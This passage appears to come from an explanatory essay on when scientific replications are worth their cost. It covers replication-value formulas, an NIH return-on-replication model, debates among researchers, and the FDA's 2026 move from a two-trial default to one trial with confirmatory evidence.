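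The district would also have no reason to replicate a success with the $2 million exercise. Even after a failed replication, the exercise would have a 6% chance of working, and a 6% chance of gaining $2 million is worth more than the risk of wasting $100,000.

### Which findings to replicate

Funders seldom know payoffs this precisely, so some researchers have looked for measures that are easier to obtain. Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, define the value of a replication as the importance of being right about a claim multiplied by the probability that we are currently wrong. They estimate importance from citations and uncertainty from sample size:

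replication value = citations / (age in years + 1) × 1/√(sample size)

A three-year-old nap study with 100 participants and 40 citations would score 1.0. A study of the same age with 400 participants would need 80 citations to match it.

Isager and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are rough. Citations are a poor guide to a finding's importance to patients or schools, and a study's past citation rate may not continue. Sample size doesn't account for poor design, selective reporting or how plausible the claim was. A huge study can still be flawed, so the formula can give a low score to one that badly needs an independent check. They therefore suggest using the formula only to draw up a shortlist, then examining each study on it, including what a replication would cost and how much it could reduce the uncertainty.

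As a first test, they compared 167 psychology studies that other researchers had replicated with 4,071 from published meta-analyses, most of which probably had no replication. The median score was 1.01 for the replicated studies and 0.22 for the others. So the formula's scores roughly match replicators' choices, but those choices may not be good ones. The citation counts also came from 2020, after the replications, which may have raised the counts by drawing attention to the originals.

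*Commentary on Isager et al. (2021)* points out that the score barely separates studies with more than about 500 participants, and proposes using the logarithm of the sample size. *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact* would replace citations and sample size with those three qualities and the information a replication would provide. Isager and colleagues replied that they had mainly wanted to give an example of a well-justified measure and start a discussion.

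Feldman (2025) objects to the whole approach in *The value of replications goes beyond replicability*. Replications make up only about 0.2% of publications in psychology and 0.5% in education, so Feldman thinks almost any first replication of a published article is worth having. Replicators also find errors in the original, improve its measures, clarify its theory and produce materials that others can use. Feldman leads a team that has completed more than 120 replications, and discloses that this probably influenced these views.

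Feldman's most convincing objection is that journals might use the score to reject replications while not testing new research the same way. Reviewers have already cited the score when judging the team's work. Once a replication is finished, its cost is no longer a reason not to publish its result, and rejecting it because of its score would add to selective publication. But the rarity of replications does not show that each one is worth more than a new study. A replication of a finding that few people use may still be worth less than it costs.

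### Testing a theory another way

The best choice also depends on which claim we care about. In *How can we make sound replication decisions?*, Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) advise comparing how much information two studies of similar cost would provide about the question. If the question is whether a theory is true, testing another of its predictions will often provide more information than repeating the first study.

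Suppose the theory that sleep strengthens every kind of memory is 50% likely to be true. We are already fairly confident that naps help people remember words, which is certain if the theory is true and 80% likely if it is false. A replication of that finding has an 80% chance of succeeding if the theory is true and a 65% chance if it is false, so a success multiplies the odds on the theory by only about 1.2. The theory also predicts that naps help people learn a tune on the piano, which is only 20% likely if the theory is false. A successful piano study would multiply the odds by 4.

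For the narrower claim that naps help people remember words, the replication is much better evidence, with a Bayes factor of 16. Davis-Stober and colleagues also note an argument that evidence from tests of different predictions is hard to combine.

Davis-Stober and colleagues describe two attitudes to scientific literature. People who see it as a "Book of Truths" want every published finding to be reliable, so they favor many replications. People who see it as a "Book of Conversations" expect some findings to be wrong and would rather have a wider range of studies. Davis-Stober and colleagues think the first attitude suits a vaccine that billions of people may receive, because a mistake could harm many of them. This fits the nap calculation, in which the replication is more valuable when acting on a false claim would do more harm.

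### How much should funders spend?

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. suggested at his confirmation hearing for US health secretary that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) should spend at least 20% of its budget on replications, or almost $10 billion a year. Jordan Dworkin tried to work out a better figure in the Institute for Progress' *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025). The analysis compares the cost of a replication with the research money it could save:

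return = chance of overturning the study × later research avoided × cost per paper / cost of the replication

A return of 1 means the replication saves as much as it costs. Dworkin estimates that a new paper costs about $300,000, because a typical grant of $2.4 million produces about eight papers. A replication costs about $75,000, based on a project in cancer biology. The chance of overturning an average study is 11%. A failed replication reduces the original study's citations by 10% in the first year and 35% after a few years.

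Most citations have little influence on the studies that contain them. A paper with 50 citations entirely inspired about 2% of the studies that cite it and shaped a core part of another 7.5%. Dworkin assumes that preventing a citation would change 85% of a study in the first group and 25% of a study in the second. On average, preventing one citation therefore redirects about 3.6% of a paper's worth of research, or roughly $11,000.

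The next table gives the returns for replications three years after publication. The last column shows roughly what the returns would be if citations fell by 14%, the average drop in the study of 228 failed replications described earlier.

| Original paper | Citations expected in 15 years | Chance of overturning it | Return | Return if citations fall by 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 50 | 11% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
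| Influential | 200 | 20% | 1.36 | 0.5 |
| Very influential and doubted | 600 | 33% | 7.77 | 3.1 |

It would therefore waste money to replicate typical papers, but under either assumption it would be worthwhile to replicate very influential papers that researchers doubt. Dworkin estimates that about 7% of NIH-funded papers would give a return above 1.5. Replicating all of that 7% would cost $675 million a year, or 1.4% of the agency's budget.

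That estimate depends heavily on its inputs. The 11% comes from 110 reports that mostly checked or reanalysed the original data. That figure includes every paper whose conclusions the checks overturned and half of those whose conclusions they substantially weakened. Dworkin accepts that new data might overturn more conclusions.

The model also includes only the value of overturning a finding, because researchers seldom wait for a replication before building on a study. That is reasonable when people already trust the finding, but a successful replication matters more when they don't. Suppose the original nap team had reported the best of five tests, leaving a 33% probability that the claim is true. The district would then schedule naps only if a replication succeeded, so the replication's entire value, about $23,000, would come from the chance of success.

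Stuart Buck, who had funded the cancer biology project, had already proposed in *We Should Do More Direct Replications in Science* (2024) that US science agencies spend at least a thousandth of their budgets on replication. He thought even $50 million a year would be transformative. An NIH official had told him that exact replications teach us little and that the money should go to studies that extend a finding. Buck replied that researchers need to know which findings are worth extending. Repeating a study can also reveal details that nobody knew were important. Two laboratories studying breast cancer cells got inconsistent results for about a year, until they visited each other and discovered that it mattered how fast they stirred a tissue sample.

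Buck and Dworkin discussed the model in the Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*. Buck doubted that funders should concentrate on recent papers. A probably fraudulent 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease had more than 3,600 citations, more than 400 of them from at least 15 years after publication. It also influenced papers that cited only later work based on it. Dworkin answered that replication has a high value in the model for any paper with many citations still to come. With a 33% chance of failure, replicating the Alzheimer's paper three years after publication would have returned 59 times the cost, compared with 39 times after five years and 9 times after ten.

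Buck thought indirect influence made an old paper more valuable to replicate. Dworkin thought that once hundreds of studies had built on a paper, one failed replication would change little, and it might be better to replicate the successors. The citation record of a 1975 psychology paper on the illusion of control supports Dworkin's view. A 2021 replication with more than 10,800 participants contradicted the paper, which still receives about 200 citations a year. The replication had received 42 in four years.

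Buck also argued that researchers' response to replications can change. The NIH could show replication results beside the original study in its PubMed database, or mark down grant applicants who cite a study but ignore its replication. Dworkin agreed. If such measures work, they could raise the return on every replication, including those funders have already paid for.

### Replicate only what people use?

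Stephan Lewandowsky and Klaus Oberauer argue that it is more efficient to publish findings first and replicate only those that attract interest. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, scientists got 125 positive results, 45 of them false. Replicating every positive result would take 125 more studies. If only a fifth attract interest, replicating those would take 25 studies and leave money for 100 new ones.

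Of the 100 positive results that nobody replicates, 36 will be false. They do little harm if people ignore them, but a reader who comes across an unreplicated result later needs to know that nobody has checked it. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe a proposal by Lewandowsky and Oberauer for journals to label each original study "provisional" and invite others to replicate it. If the replication succeeded, the study would become a permanent publication with the replicators as coauthors. If it failed, the journal would withdraw the study and publish a record of the failure.

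The label is a good idea, but withdrawing a study after one failure is too severe. Replications with 80% power would fail for one in five true findings, which would then be wrongly withdrawn. If funders wait until a finding attracts interest, other researchers may already have built on a mistake. In Dworkin's model, delaying the replication of an influential paper from three years to six cuts the replication's return from 1.36 to 0.71. Funders would do better to predict which findings people will use, even though their predictions will sometimes be wrong.

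### Why drug companies ran two trials

Drug regulators have long had to decide whether a second study is worth its cost. In 1962 the US Congress gave the FDA authority to require "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The agency interpreted this to mean two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. Such a trial is one that can separate the drug's effect from a placebo effect, biased observation or a change that would have happened anyway.

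Each trial normally has to show a benefit at the one-sided 2.5% level. If the drug does nothing and the trials are independent, the chance that both succeed is

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625

or about 1 in 1,600. Garrett (2026), in *Doubling down on a single study approach to FDA approval*, warns that the error rate rises if only one of the two trials has to succeed. For a useless drug, the chance of at least one success is 4.9%, so a regulator needs to know about every trial the company ran.

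Berry Consultants' *The rumored shift to a one trial standard for FDA substantial evidence* explains that a single trial could match the two-trial error rate with a significance threshold of 0.000625. If each of two trials has 90% power, the chance that both succeed is 81%. One trial with the stricter threshold can have the same 81% power with about 20% fewer patients than the two trials combined.

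Two separate trials and one combined trial can have different chances of success if the drug helps some patients but not others. Held stresses the chance of approval when the drug has no effect in one of the two trials. Suppose the drug works in the first trial's patients, giving that trial 90% power, but not in the second's. Both trials would succeed only about 2% of the time. A single trial of the same patients, with a threshold of 0.000625, would succeed about 17% of the time. If it did, doctors might give the drug to many people it doesn't help.

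### The change to one trial

The FDA's new default is one trial with confirmatory evidence, not simply one large trial at a stricter threshold in place of two. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a revised draft guidance issued in June, lists this option first among the ways to meet the legal standard, followed by more than one trial. The FDA's 2019 draft listed two trials first. Confirmatory evidence can include animal studies, results from similar drugs and data on how the drug affects the body. Companies will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or "strong" confirmatory evidence, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

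The draft is not binding, and public comment closed in September. Prasad and Makary had left their posts by December, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only if the evidence is "exceptionally compelling". In September 2026 the leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a rigid default.

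Prasad and Makary gave several reasons for the change. A pivotal trial, the kind that supports approval, costs an estimated $30 million to $150 million and can take years. The two-trial rule dates from a time when scientists understood much less about how drugs work. Two badly designed trials can both mislead, and reviewers can examine one trial more closely than two. The FDA would still ask for a second trial in some cases, such as when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome.

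Jeff Allen of Friends of Cancer Research told STAT that two independently conducted trials increase confidence in a result. *FDA's New Default*, from Cytel, points out that two trials may not be fully independent, in which case the true false-positive rate is higher than 0.000625. *Redefining Regulatory Proof*, by Lega, Provencher and colleagues, describes the new policy as a move from replication to coherence, meaning that different kinds of evidence have to fit together.

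Others worry about how the FDA will apply the rule. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports concern about how much discretion the agency will have to ask for a second trial. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication, calls for the agency to apply the same rigorous standards to all new products.

Companies that run only one trial also take on a new risk. Clinical Supply Leader supposes that each trial has a 4% chance of a supply failure or similar problem serious enough to ruin its data. The chance of losing all the trial data is then 4% for a company with one trial and 0.16% for a company with two independent trials.

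### What a second trial buys

Suppose 30% of the drugs that reach pivotal trials work, and each trial is sound, with 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate. After one success, a drug has a 94% chance of working. A second trial would stop nearly all of the 6% that don't work, but by chance it would also fail 10% of the drugs that do. If a second trial costs $100 million, the FDA's old two-trial rule made companies spend about $1.7 billion for each useless drug it kept off the market after a first success. Patients also had to wait longer for the drugs that worked.

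If only 10% of drugs worked, a fifth of those that passed one trial would be useless. A second trial would then cost about $510 million for each useless drug it stopped. The case for one trial is therefore stronger if Prasad and Makary are right that modern biology helps companies choose drugs more likely to work.

A second successful trial has a Bayes factor of 0.90/0.025, or 36. To replace that trial completely, the confirmatory evidence, including animal studies, would have to be 36 times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't. Companies also use much of this evidence to decide which drugs to test. If we already used it to give the drug a 30% chance of working, counting it again would overstate the case for the drug.

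The number of patients matters too. If ten million people took a useless cholesterol drug that cost $500 a year, they would waste $5 billion in the first year, which is more than it cost to stop such a drug under the old rule. If 2,000 people took a useless drug for a rare disease at $100,000 a year, the waste would be $200 million a year, and a second trial would be much harder to justify on cost alone. Those patients may also have no other treatment while they wait. If the FDA holds both drugs to a single default, it will require too little evidence for the first or too much for the second.
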